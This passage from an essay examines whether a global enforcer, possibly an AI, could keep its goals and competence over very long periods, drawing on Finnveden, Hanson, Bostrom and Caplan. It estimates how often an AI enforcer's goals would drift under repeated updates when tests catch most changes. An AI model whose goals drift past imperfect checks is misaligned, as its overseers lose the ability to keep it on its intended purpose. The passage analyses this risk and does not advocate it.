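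Even so, the history shows how demanding their claim is. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of failure below about 7 in 10 million. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent for a state, but it gives an even chance of lasting only about 700 years.

### Purpose and competence

Finnveden and colleagues worry mainly about an enforcer's goals, while Hanson worries about its ability to achieve them. Both could be right. An enforcer might keep its goals perfectly intact and still become steadily worse at achieving them. This decay would not necessarily bring the enforcer down, and might mainly harm the people under it. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable.

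Bostrom and Hanson disagree about how rivals affect an enforcer. Bostrom sees outside rivals as a threat to its purpose, because they punish any restraint that makes it less productive. Hanson thinks they also expose incompetence and replace institutions that have stopped working. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it loses both effects.

An AI enforcer would still face opponents inside its territory. People trying to build a forbidden weapon would look for new ways to hide it, and the methods that worked would spread, as they have in doping. The enforcer would have to learn new methods in response, but learning is the most likely cause of drift in an AI system's goals. Suppose each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing its goals, and tests catch 99 percent of those changes. The enforcer would have an even chance of keeping its original goals for about 690,000 years if it were updated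 once a year, but for only about 1,900 years if it were updated daily.

Better tests would lengthen both periods, but the enforcer could also slow down its contest with evaders. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution very afraid of drift could halt technological progress and avoid questions its founders had not considered. Evaders would then have fewer new methods, and the enforcer would have less to learn. But everybody else would have to give up new medicines as well as new weapons. A ban on all progress would restrict people far more than most limits on competition do.

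Bostrom's less drastic suggestion is to keep many different societies inside the singleton. Regions could try different methods of enforcement, and the central authority could copy the ones that worked. This would replace some of the competition that Hanson thinks keeps institutions competent. But the central authority would choose the winners, so the experiments would improve enforcement only if the authority could recognise good results and wanted them. It would also have to prevent any successful region from becoming a rival, which gives it a reason to hold back the regions that do best.

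A competent world government could also be dangerous. *Beware Competent World Govt* discusses futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Hanson had hoped futarchy would make governments more competent, but he now worries that a world government using it might aim to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content. It could then be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, even as humanity gradually shrank towards extinction.
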